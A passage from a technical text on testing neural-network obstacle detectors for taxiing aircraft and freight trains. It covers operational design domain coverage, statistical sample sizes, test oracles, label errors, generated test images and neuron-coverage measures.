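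| Images counted | Miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| All | 3.7% |
| Pavement background | 6.0% |
| Small objects | 8.0% |
| Low sun ahead | 8.9% |
| Small objects with low sun ahead | 26% |
| Small objects against pavement with low sun ahead | 50% |

The overall average and the averages for each of the 17 conditions are well within the limit. The problem first appears in the results for pairs of conditions, and locating it requires the results for three conditions together. If the component confirms an obstacle after 6 detections in 12 images, and the images are independent, it will miss 39% of the affected obstacles.

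At a real airport the average would look even better, because such encounters are rare. But if they make up one encounter in 1,000, they alone cause 3.9 misses in 10,000 encounters, nearly twice the permitted total of 2.

Testers therefore need to weight the results in two ways. To find weak spots, they should count each combination equally, using the same number of images for each. To check the permitted miss rate, which is an average over encounters in service, they should weight each combination by how often it occurs there. Gariel and colleagues recommend separate limits for particular distances, weather and light, and important combinations of these should have their own limits too.

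### Describing the operational design domain

The five factors came from one requirement. For a whole ODD, Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups: the environment (such as weather or image brightness), the aircraft's operation (such as altitude or pitch) and the health of the system (such as a failed sensor). Developers give each parameter a range and, where it matters, a distribution of how often each value occurs.

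Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component for take-off, with speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. On a graph these ranges form a rectangle, but the real domain is smaller. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet would be an "infeasible corner case", because no airport has a runway that high. They call a data point an "inlier" if an error has moved it into the domain and made it look valid, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000.

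These categories help developers decide which data to train on, which to test on and which to reject in flight. They do not give a coverage percentage, and Kaakai and colleagues left a process for verifying coverage to a later paper.

### Measuring coverage of the domain

EASA's concept paper suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this idea into a procedure:

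1. Merge parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no important difference.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the link follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Use those links to remove combinations that cannot occur or do not affect safety.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where it matters more for safety.
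5. Compare the remaining combinations with the scenarios already run, list the missing ones, run new scenarios for them and repeat.

Coverage is the number of combinations with at least one data point divided by the number that remain after step 3. It must reach 100%.

They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend.

| Parameter | Bins at first | Bins kept |
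|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude, up to 1,500 feet either way | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb or descent rate | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's climb or descent rate | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach, 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

They then removed combinations in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in the time left. The own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the intruder flies level, and a near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With *τ* seconds left, the largest altitude difference that matters is

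*h*(*τ*) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × *τ* ÷ 60) feet.

At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds onward it is the full 1,500 feet. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together these steps left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer than before.

The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Such low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for it, but it shows that a large data set can still miss most combinations. The list of missing combinations is more useful, since testers can turn it into new scenarios.

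Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this is true only under their assumptions. The formula for *h*(*τ*) is sound as long as the intruder flies level. Removing the cases where the aircraft are moving apart is harder to defend. An aircraft that is below the intruder and descending is safe while it keeps descending, but a network that wrongly advised it to climb could create a conflict, and the remaining tests would not cover that case. The largest reduction, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, comes from fixing the intruder's climb rate and ignoring the previous advice. Both are inputs to the system, so a project that reached 100% coverage of the reduced set would still have to test climbing intruders and other previous advice.

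Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still behave incorrectly on a covered combination, because coverage shows only that the combination was tested. They tried the procedure on only a few parameters, all numerical. It does not yet handle categories with no natural order, such as the type of background behind an obstacle, so a camera project would have to treat those separately.

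### Filled bins and realistic proportions

A test set can fill nearly every bin and still have the wrong proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification* compares the share of data in each bin, *Q*, with the share expected in service, *P*, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P* × log(*P* ÷ *Q*), summed over all bins.

*D* is 0 when the shares match and grows as they differ. In the paper, a *D* of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. The altitude differences in its VerticalCAS data filled 89.65% of the bins, but *D* was 1.04 because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the expected distribution extended to 2,800 feet.

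The same altitude data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The paper therefore requires a parameter to pass both measures, once every bin has at least one data point. But the expected distribution was an assumption based on expert judgement, so a poor score may mean that either the data or the assumption is wrong.

For the taxiing aircraft, a set of 10,080 images can't both fill every bin and have realistic proportions. A set with 30 images per combination has far too much low sun to be realistic. If the proportions were realistic, with one image in 1,000 from the weak combination, the set would have only about 10 from that combination, perhaps all from a single approach. Testers can keep two sets, or one set with a known weight for each combination.

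### Conditions missing from the model

Every coverage percentage so far depends on which factors people chose to list. The taxiing aircraft's requirement excludes falling rain, but pavement stays wet after the rain stops, and wet pavement reflects the sky. The example model has no factor for wet pavement, so testers could cover all 336 combinations on dry pavement, report 100% coverage and miss a failure on a wet taxiway. If somebody then adds pavement condition as a sixth factor, with the values "dry" and "wet", the same images cover 50% of the combinations and 88% of the pairs.

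Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for the resulting data, which seem to lie within the ODD but would lie outside it if the developers had described it properly. In their take-off example, the developers specified only speed and altitude, not air temperature. In warmer air, the component receives a speed that looks normal and gives a response suited to different conditions. Monitoring in flight may not catch this, because the monitor checks the same incomplete list of parameters.

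Expert review is the first defence. In its concept paper, EASA asks specialists in both the aircraft system and the learnt component to check the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. A pilot or an airport driver would probably think of wet pavement. A structured method can help the reviewers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) derives the component's ODD step by step from the system's users, tasks and operating conditions. The resulting ODD for a collision-avoidance system was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, but may still be incomplete.

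Incident reports and service records can reveal what the experts forgot. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4, so their flights would show that the specified range was too narrow. The developers can then extend the range or exclude cargo aircraft. But this evidence comes late, and a new type of component has no service record.

Test failures can reveal missing test conditions. If the component misses 40 obstacles, for example, testers can check whether those images share something the test conditions leave out, such as puddles. They then add that condition, collect images for it and test again. EASA's concept paper warns that this may require a new, independent test set.

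Some researchers use a program to find the factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes CIT4DNN, which uses a second neural network to compress images into a short list of numbers, divides the range of those numbers into regions and covers combinations of regions. This method could find a difference that nobody had named. But an assessor would find it hard to trace a region to a requirement, and the program is unlikely to learn about wet pavement from images that show only dry pavement.

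Random recordings of real taxi operations are a useful complement because they can capture conditions that testers did not think of. If the pavement is wet in 10% of operations, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 100 wet ones. But a condition that occurs once in 10,000 operations has a 90% chance of being absent from the sample.

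## Test images, expected results and sample sizes

For each condition on their list, the taxiing aircraft's testers need images, a rule for deciding whether the component responded correctly, and enough approaches to support a claimed miss rate. The altitude alerter's tester only had to enter 10,301 feet, read the expected result from the requirement and run the test once.

### Four sources of test images

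Cameras on aircraft in ordinary service produce the most realistic images, but few of those images show an obstacle. If an obstacle appears once in every 10,000 taxi operations, testers need a million operations to record 100 encounters. Nobody measures the distance to these obstacles, either. Labellers who know an object's real width can estimate its distance from its width in the image, but at 66 metres a one-pixel error shifts the estimate for a 0.5-metre object by about 5 metres. The estimate is therefore far too imprecise to distinguish an alert at 66.3 metres, which passes, from one at 66.1 metres, which fails.

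Testers can instead stage encounters on a closed taxiway, using a real camera in real light. They measure a suitcase, put it on the pavement and record the aircraft's position with a precise satellite receiver, so they know the suitcase's size and distance to within centimetres. But at ten approaches an hour, 15,000 approaches take 1,500 hours, and testers can't schedule conditions such as mist with a low sun.

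A simulator draws the scene from a three-dimensional model. The tester sets the size and distance, so both are exact, and can simulate mist as easily as sunshine. However, a real camera might not have produced the same pixels. This matters most for distant obstacles, because an object 10 pixels wide consists largely of edges, and the simulator may render edges differently from a real lens.

The fourth source is an image generator, a neural network that produces pictures from a text description. The pictures can look like photographs, but the objects in them aren't real, so they have no true size or distance. The tester knows only what was requested in the description.

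| Source | Cost | Realism | Certainty about size and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in service | Low per hour, very high per obstacle | Highest | Poor, unless another sensor measured them |
| Staged | High per approach | High, but with few objects and places | Within centimetres |
| Simulated | Low once the model exists | Depends on the simulator | Exact within the simulation |
| Generated | Low once the generator is trained | Can look photographic | None |

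These sources work best together because testers can repeat some of the staged approaches in the simulator and compare the results. If the component misses 3% of obstacles in simulation and 12% on the taxiway under the same conditions, they should not use the simulator to estimate a miss rate. Agreement in clear weather is only weak evidence that the simulator simulates mist accurately.

Many projects will have to use artificial images. When Peleska and colleagues wrote their freight train study in 2023, no public data set of real railway obstacles existed. They expected that even after such data sets appeared, developers would rely heavily on augmented images, which are altered or extended versions of real ones.

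Testers can also select images because they are difficult. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes choosing a measure of data quality, such as coverage of the ODD, and adding images until the test set reaches a target value. Testers then check whether the component performs worse on the new images, which would show that the images expose defects. In trials with a stop sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks, measured performance fell on the enlarged sets. Such a set is good for finding faults, but its miss rate does not estimate the miss rate in service, because testers chose the images for their difficulty.

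### Separating test images from training images

Developers test on images they did not use for training, but these can still be too similar to the training images. Suppose they record 100 approaches of 12 images each and put a random fifth of the images in the test set. Nearly every test image then has a neighbour in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later, so the network can do well by remembering the scene.

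They should therefore divide the data by approach, so that all 12 images go into the same set. Even then, the same suitcase may appear in both sets, on the same taxiway and the same afternoon. If the component has to work at airports where nobody collected training data, all the images from some airports should be in the test set only. Some objects should also be in the test set only, because a test with a suitcase from the training set cannot show how the component responds to other suitcases.

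Simulated and generated images need the same care. If a simulator uses the same 3D model of a luggage cart for training and test images, the network is tested on an object it was trained on, even if the camera angle is new. A generator trained on the network's training images tends to reproduce their gaps. If none of those images show wet pavement, the generated test images may not either.

### When a detection counts as correct

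A test oracle is the rule that decides whether the output for a test input is correct. For bounding boxes, researchers commonly use intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Under a common rule, a detection is correct if it scores 0.5 or more.

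This rule is much stricter for distant objects. Suppose the predicted box is the same size as the labelled box but 4 pixels too far to the right.

| Size of both boxes | Shared area | Total area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 pixels | 60 | 140 | 0.43, a miss |
| 100 by 100 pixels | 9,600 | 10,400 | 0.92, a detection |

The first result makes no sense for the taxiing aircraft, because its requirement allows a bearing error of 2 degrees, or about 58 pixels near the centre of the example camera's image. A box 4 pixels off would still give the pilot a good warning. The oracle should therefore follow the requirement and count an approach as a detection if the component outputs "obstacle" before the distance falls below 66.2 metres, with a bearing within 2 degrees of the true one. Box overlap can still help developers compare networks during training.

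An alert can also satisfy this rule by luck. If the component reacts to an oil stain beside the suitcase, the bearing and timing may both be right. Following ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, Peleska and colleagues treat a correct answer reached for the wrong reason as an error. Their example is a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face under it, and so might overlook a hat on a table. To check for this on the taxiway, the testers repeat some approaches without the suitcase. If the alert still sounds, the earlier detection doesn't count.

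### Errors in the labels

With recorded images, the expected result depends on a person's label. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) examined ten photographs from a public collection of faces. People had labelled all ten as showing eyeglasses and wavy hair, but a classifier disagreed. One photograph showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair. Half the photographs were therefore mislabelled, but this rate does not apply to the whole collection because all ten were disputed cases.

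Even a low rate of labelling errors is a problem when the permitted miss rate is 2 in 10,000. If one label in 1,000 marks an obstacle that is not there, 15,000 labelled encounters include about 15 such errors. A perfect component would correctly report no obstacle in those cases, but the test would record about 15 misses.

The opposite error makes the component look better than it is. If the labeller overlooks a faint grey box, the network will often overlook it too, and nobody counts the miss. Testers tend to recheck labels only when a test fails, which removes the errors that count against the component and keeps the ones in its favour. They should also recheck a random sample of the passes. Staged encounters largely avoid the problem because the testers place the obstacle themselves.

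### Generating images from requirements

Mozumder and colleagues developed a method that produces both the images and the oracle from a written requirement. Every requirement has the form "if a precondition holds, then the component shall satisfy a postcondition". In one of their examples, if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, a driving network shall not accelerate.

The example requirement is based on Virginia's law against following too closely but is deliberately weaker, because it applies only at very short distances and forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking. Any network that violates the requirement therefore also violates the law, but a network that satisfies it may still follow too closely.

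The preconditions use terms from a glossary, a fixed list of image features such as "in the same lane" or "7 to 10 meters away". The method then has four steps:

1. A program labels each training image with the glossary terms that apply. For driving images, it derives them from a scene graph, which records the objects in view and their positions relative to the car. For faces and animals, a second network answers yes-or-no questions about each image.
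2. The program selects the images that satisfy the precondition and uses them to fine-tune an existing image generator, which means training it a little further. Each requirement gets its own version.
3. The generator produces new images from the text of the precondition.
4. The postcondition becomes the oracle. For the driving example, a program checks that the acceleration in the network's output is not above zero.

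Nobody has to label the generated images, because each one takes its expected result from the requirement. This only works if the image satisfies the requirement's precondition, and fine-tuning the generator helps a great deal with that. Without fine-tuning, the generator responded to the driving descriptions with images that showed cars coming the wrong way and varied in camera height. Fine-tuning took about 50 to 85 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor.

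The main study had 19 requirements, and a case study added 4 more.

| Images | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 3 shall still be labelled 3. |
| Faces | 6 | A person with eyeglasses and a hat shall be labelled as wearing eyeglasses. |
| Simulated driving | 7 | With a vehicle close on the left, the car shall not steer left. |
| Animals (case study) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs shall be labelled as some kind of bird. |

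In the main study, an average of 91.9% of the generated images matched their preconditions. For the driving images, which are closest to the taxiing aircraft's task, the average was 82.3%, and the worst requirement had a rate of 65%. The researchers used other networks to check the matches, and these networks made mistakes. When the researchers looked at samples for the worst requirement, most of the images marked as mismatches seemed to match the precondition.

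They then generated ten sets of 1,000 tests for each requirement and found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. A single failing image was enough for a requirement to count, which makes this result less impressive. For requirements with pass rates of 90% or more, nobody checked by eye whether the failing images were suitable. For the others, several researchers examined 30 failing images from each test set.

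From these checks, they estimated false positive rates below 11.5%. A false positive here is a test that fails although its image does not satisfy the precondition, so the failure proves nothing about the network. The rate is a share of all tests rather than of the failures:

false positive rate = share of tests that fail × share of failing images that don't match.

If 11% of tests fail and every failure is spurious, the false positive rate is still only 11%. One of the driving requirements is close to this case.

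### Two requirements about distance

That requirement was for the car to accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. About 11.3% of the tests failed. In all 30 of the failing images examined, the generator had violated the precondition by putting a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead, where not accelerating is sensible.

Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator had not learnt the distance precisely, since even people find it hard to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5 in an image. The fine-tuning images included some of cars 16 to 25 metres ahead. When they removed those images and retrained the generator, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image did not match the precondition either. The false positive rate fell from 11.3% to 0.1%.

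But this remedy also narrowed the test. Images with cars at 16 to 25 metres satisfy the precondition, and a network might wrongly hesitate in these cases. A generator trained without such images will probably produce few of them, so the new tests mostly show emptier roads.

The other requirement was that the car shall decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. A large share of the tests failed, and this time the images matched the precondition. They showed a red light, but it was so far down the road that a driver would not need to slow down yet. The network may have behaved reasonably, and the tests revealed an implicit requirement. The researchers suggested adding "within 25 meters" to the written one.

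The taxiing aircraft's developers could use generated images in the same way, to find out early what their requirement does not specify, but not to show that the alert sounds by 66.2 metres. A generator that fails to distinguish 10 metres from less than 10 will not reliably place a suitcase at 70 metres instead of 60.

The case study with animals also raised the question of what an oracle should accept when an image shows two objects. Three image classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. The insect requirement had the most failures, 932 across the three classifiers, and all three failed on 36.3% of them. Many of these images showed an insect on a flower, such as a moth on a daisy, and the classifiers named the flower. Mozumder and colleagues note that the developer has to decide whether naming the flower is a fault. An obstacle detector that may report several objects per image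 should find both.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a method that adapts an image generator to individual images, so it does not need a specially prepared data set. The method produced more informative failures than earlier generators, but generated images still have no measured distances, however realistic they are.

### How many encounters are enough

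Suppose the component detects every obstacle in *n* independent encounters. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For *p* = 0.1, the testers need at least 29 encounters, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. If they allow for one miss, they need 46. By the same calculation, the taxiing aircraft's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires far more encounters.

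| Misses in the test | Encounters for a miss rate below 0.1 | Encounters for a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 46 | about 23,700 |
| 2 | 61 | about 31,500 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 29 encounters but extend the test to 46 after seeing one miss, a component with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1 gets a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%, so the claim of 95% confidence no longer holds.

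A test that allows no misses is short but often fails good components. A component with a true miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target, has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. A developer who can run more encounters may prefer a plan that allows one or two misses.

These figures assume that the encounters are a random sample of those the requirement covers, in the proportions expected in service. No realistic programme of staged approaches will include 15,000 encounters, and at one obstacle per 10,000 taxi operations, recording that many in service would take 150 million operations. So most of the evidence for the target would have to come from simulation, or the developers would have to lower the performance they require from the camera.

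One way to reduce the number of test encounters needed is to add independent sensors. If three sensors each miss 5.8% of obstacles and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same obstacle in about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. Each sensor needs only 50 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of 5.8%. But the testers then have to show that the misses are unrelated, for example that mist does not affect all three sensors, and 50 encounters are not enough to show that.

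### Applying the numbers to each condition

The example coverage model has 84 possible kinds of encounter. To support a miss rate below 0.1 for each kind, testers need 29 encounters of that kind without a miss, or 84 × 29 = 2,436 in total. To support the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each kind, they would need about 1.26 million in total.

The smaller test is good at finding serious weaknesses but not milder ones. In the earlier example, the component missed 39% of small obstacles against pavement with a low sun ahead. The chance that it would detect all 29 such obstacles is less than one in a million. But a component that misses 1% of obstacles in low sun, 50 times the permitted rate, has a 75% chance of passing. Testers would need 299 encounters without a miss to support a rate below 1%.

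With so many kinds of encounter, some that the network handles poorly may also pass by luck. If ten of the 84 have a true miss rate of 0.1, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. To have 95% confidence in all 84 results together, testers need 71 encounters of each kind, or 5,964 in total.

If none of the 2,436 encounters ends in a miss, testers can also claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate, averaged equally over the 84 kinds, is below 0.12%. This limit is six times the permitted 0.02%.

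### Measuring a miss rate near its limit

Pai's 10% limit for single images needs a different calculation, because the test will contain many misses and testers have to measure their rate accurately. Pai allows the measurement to be wrong by half the gap between the limits of 0.1 in the test and 0.124 in service, ε = 0.012, and accepts a chance of δ = 0.001 that the error is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, then gives the number of images:

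*n* ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²) = 26,393.

The sample size depends mainly on the tolerance. If Pai had used the whole gap of 0.024 as the tolerance, about 6,600 images would have been enough, but that would have left no margin.

The inequality holds whatever the true miss rate is, and Pai points out that this makes it pessimistic. The normal approximation, which uses the fact that the rate is near 10%, gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and chance of error. Both calculations assume that the images are independent and representative of the ODD.

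Pai suggests that the same procedure could also give the size of the training set. This formula alone doesn't justify that, because it applies to a network chosen without reference to the images. Training fits the weights to the training images, so the network's miss rate on them will usually underestimate its miss rate on new images, however large the training set is.

### The Bremen method

Peleska and colleagues at the University of Bremen offer two statistical tests for their freight trains. The trains can tolerate a much higher miss rate than the taxiing aircraft because they have several detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a design with three independent modules, each with two channels, and a voter that accepts a result only if all three modules agree. With this design, a miss rate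 of 4% for a single network is acceptable.

The first test treats the network as a closed box. Testers run *n* independent images of obstacles, calculate the measured miss rate *p̂* and add a margin:

margin = 1 ÷ (2*n*) + *z* × √(*p̂* × (1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*).

*z* is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the measured rate plus the margin. With a measured rate of 4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test needs 367,702 images. This is about 14 times Pai's number, mainly because the margin is 12 times narrower.

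Peleska and colleagues see independence as the main problem with this test. Pictures of a cow, a car and a fallen tree look different to people, but a network may process two of them in almost the same way, so testers who choose varied obstacles by eye cannot show that they have exercised all the relevant parts of the network.

Their second test, which they prefer, sorts images into classes by how the network behaves. Two images belong to the same class if small steps can turn one into the other without changing the network's answer along the way. Testers identify the classes during training and validation, then run random images in batches large enough for every batch to include every class.

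The worked example uses invented figures:

1. There are 10 types of obstacle and at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 330 classes of errors.
2. Misses make up 2% of all images, and so do false alarms. Each class of errors then accounts for about 0.012% of images.
3. The number of random images needed to see every class once resembles the number of packets a collector must buy to complete a set of stickers. It averages 52,617. In simulations, 90,000 images were always enough.
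4. Five batches of 90,000 make 450,000 images. From the average of the batches and the variation between them, the researchers calculate a miss rate of 2.0% of images, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence.

The example's batches vary less than random sampling would normally produce at this size, and with typical variation the upper limit would be nearer 2.15%. More importantly, only half the images in the example contain an obstacle. As a share of those images, the upper limit is about 4.2%, slightly above the 4% that the trains can tolerate. A project therefore has to use the same definition of the miss rate in the safety assessment and in the test.

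The method also estimates the risk that the testers have overlooked a class. In a simulation, Peleska and colleagues added an unknown class that accounted for one image in 10,000, and every batch contained it. A batch missed the class only when it accounted for one image in 100,000. They conclude that any class absent from the real test must be at least that rare. The rule for tests without a miss supports this, since a class that accounts for one image in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of being absent from all 450,000 images.

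That conclusion applies only to images like those in the test. If the test set has no pictures taken in snow, the test would miss even a very common class of failures in snow. The researchers had not yet tried the second test on a trained obstacle detector, so the resources it would need for a large network were unknown.

### Video frames as samples

Images from the same approach are not independent, so Pai's test would need more than about 44 minutes of recording, even though a camera that takes 10 images a second produces 26,393 images in that time.

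Statisticians estimate the value of such a sample from *m*, the number of images per approach, and *r*, the correlation between any two of them:

independent images per approach = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

With a correlation of 0.5, 12 images from one approach are worth about 1.8 independent images. Getting the equivalent of 26,393 independent images would then take about 14,300 approaches instead of 2,200. If the images from an approach are perfectly correlated, each approach counts as one image.

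Testers who don't know the correlation can use one random image from each approach. But Pai's bound would then require 26,393 approaches, more than the 15,000 or so needed to test the encounter target directly, so for the final test they might as well run whole approaches and count how many end in a miss.

Whole approaches aren't always independent either. If a team drives towards the same suitcase 29 times in one afternoon, the approaches share the suitcase, the pavement and nearly the same light. The component may detect that suitcase every time but miss a brown one. To get 29 independent encounters of one kind, the team should vary everything that the definition of that kind doesn't specify, including the object, its position, the taxiway and the day.

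### Retesting after a failure

Suppose the component misses two of 29 obstacles with a low sun ahead. The developers add the images from those two approaches to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the test, and the component now detects all 29. But two of the 29 approaches are now in the training data, and the network may have learnt those particular scenes without getting better at detecting obstacles in low sun. The developers need 29 new approaches, with different obstacles on different days.

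They should also retest every other condition, since a change that improves performance in low sun may worsen it in mist. In the example, a full retest takes another 2,436 encounters.

The old test images lose their value as evidence even if nobody trains on them. Developers who see which approaches failed will adjust the network or its settings until those approaches pass, which indirectly fits the component to the test. They can keep the old images for regression tests, which quickly show whether a new version has become worse at something the previous one could do.

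Repeated attempts make it more likely that a version passes by chance, even if each is tested on new images. If ten successive versions all have a true miss rate of 0.1 and each is tested on 29 new encounters, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes with no misses. To keep that chance below 5%, developers who allow themselves ten attempts need 51 encounters without a miss each time. An assessor therefore has to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

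## Finding behaviour that no requirement describes

Tests based only on requirements can miss a function that nobody asked for, which is partly why testers of conventional software also measure structural coverage. Neural networks can also learn unrequested functions from coincidences in their training images.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft's developers stage all their encounters on a closed taxiway. Before each approach, the crew marks the suitcase's position with a strip of white tape, and afterwards they remove both. Tape then appears in every image of an obstacle and in no image of empty pavement. Because the tape is bright and always looks the same, training may well produce a network that responds to the tape and ignores the suitcase. Such a network would pass every test on the staged images but miss every lost suitcase in service, where there is no tape beside it.

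### Code coverage of a tiny network

A programmer could make a similar mistake in conventional code, perhaps by leaving in a condition from a calibration tool:

`alert = object || tape;`

In the staged images, the two conditions are either both true or both false. All tests pass, with 100% statement and decision coverage, but MC/DC also needs a test with only the object and a test with only the tape. A tester who looks for a requirement about tape finds none, reads the line of code and asks the programmer why the condition is there.

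A neural network has no such line to read, as an example with two inputs shows. Input *d* measures how strongly a suitcase stands out, from 0 (no suitcase) to 1, and *t* does the same for tape. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *u* × *d* + *v* × *t*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *u* × *d* − *v* × *t*)
- alert if *h*₁ > *h*₂.

Training sets the weights *u* and *v*. The result is a suitcase detector if *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, and a tape detector if *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. The table gives the values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ in brackets.

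| Image | *d* | *t* | Suitcase detector | Tape detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase with tape (tested) | 0.8 | 1 | alert (0.8, 0.2) | alert (1, 0) |
| Empty pavement (tested) | 0 | 0 | no alert (0, 1) | no alert (0, 1) |
| Suitcase without tape | 0.8 | 0 | alert (0.8, 0.2) | no alert (0, 1) |
| Tape without suitcase | 0 | 1 | no alert (0, 1) | alert (1, 0) |

Testing one image executes all three lines, so statement coverage is 100%. The second tested image produces the comparison's other outcome, which completes both decision coverage and MC/DC, if "max" counts as a single operation. Both detectors have the same coverage because they run the same code and differ only in two numbers.

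Large networks behave the same way. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured line coverage for 15 networks, the largest with 94,059 neurons. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in every network.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines:

neuron coverage = number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test ÷ number of neurons.

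They reasoned that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so a neuron that stays inactive is like a rule that no test has used. Some evidence came from a network that reads handwritten digits, in which an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. More varied images should therefore raise the coverage.

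Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons and one input, where raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces the number of active neurons from four to one and coverage from 67% to 17%. Published results also vary widely. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs used by Pei and colleagues covered 33% of the neurons in one digit-recognition network and 0.3% in a large image classifier. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%.

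With a threshold of 0, the two tested images give 100% coverage of the tape detector, because the taped suitcase activates *h*₁ and the empty pavement activates *h*₂. However, these tests do not reveal that the detector responds to tape.

Researchers then divided each neuron's output more finely. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training images. Multisection coverage splits this range into equal sections, such as five, and counts how many the tests reach. Outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five, or 60%. Boundary coverage counts neurons that the tests push outside the training range, for example to 12. Such a value may point to an unusual image, but the tester cannot tell from it whether the network's answer was wrong.

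### Measures for whole layers

Other measures compare the neurons within a layer. Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test. If a layer of four neurons outputs (5, 1, 3, 0) for one image and (2, 6, 3, 1) for another, the first neuron is the most active for one image and the second neuron for the other, so top-1 coverage is 50%.

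A very active neuron may have little influence on the answer, or may make a wrong answer more likely. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) therefore traces each decision backwards through the network to calculate how much each neuron contributed. It selects the most important neurons, sorts each one's outputs into a few clusters and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. Ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049.

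NeuraL Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, avoids thresholds and clusters by measuring how widely the outputs in each layer vary, individually and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

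NLC's developers dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. They also found that a network's last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the other layers have little effect on the score. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when testing is complete.

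### Neurons as conditions and decisions

MC/DC would be the closest model for a measure that exposes unrequested functions, since it isolates the effect of each condition. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. The paper defines four criteria, each comparing two inputs. In the table, "switches" means that a neuron goes from active to inactive or the reverse.

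| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign–sign | Switches, while no other neuron in its layer does | Switches |
| Value–sign | Changes in value, while no neuron in its layer switches | Switches |
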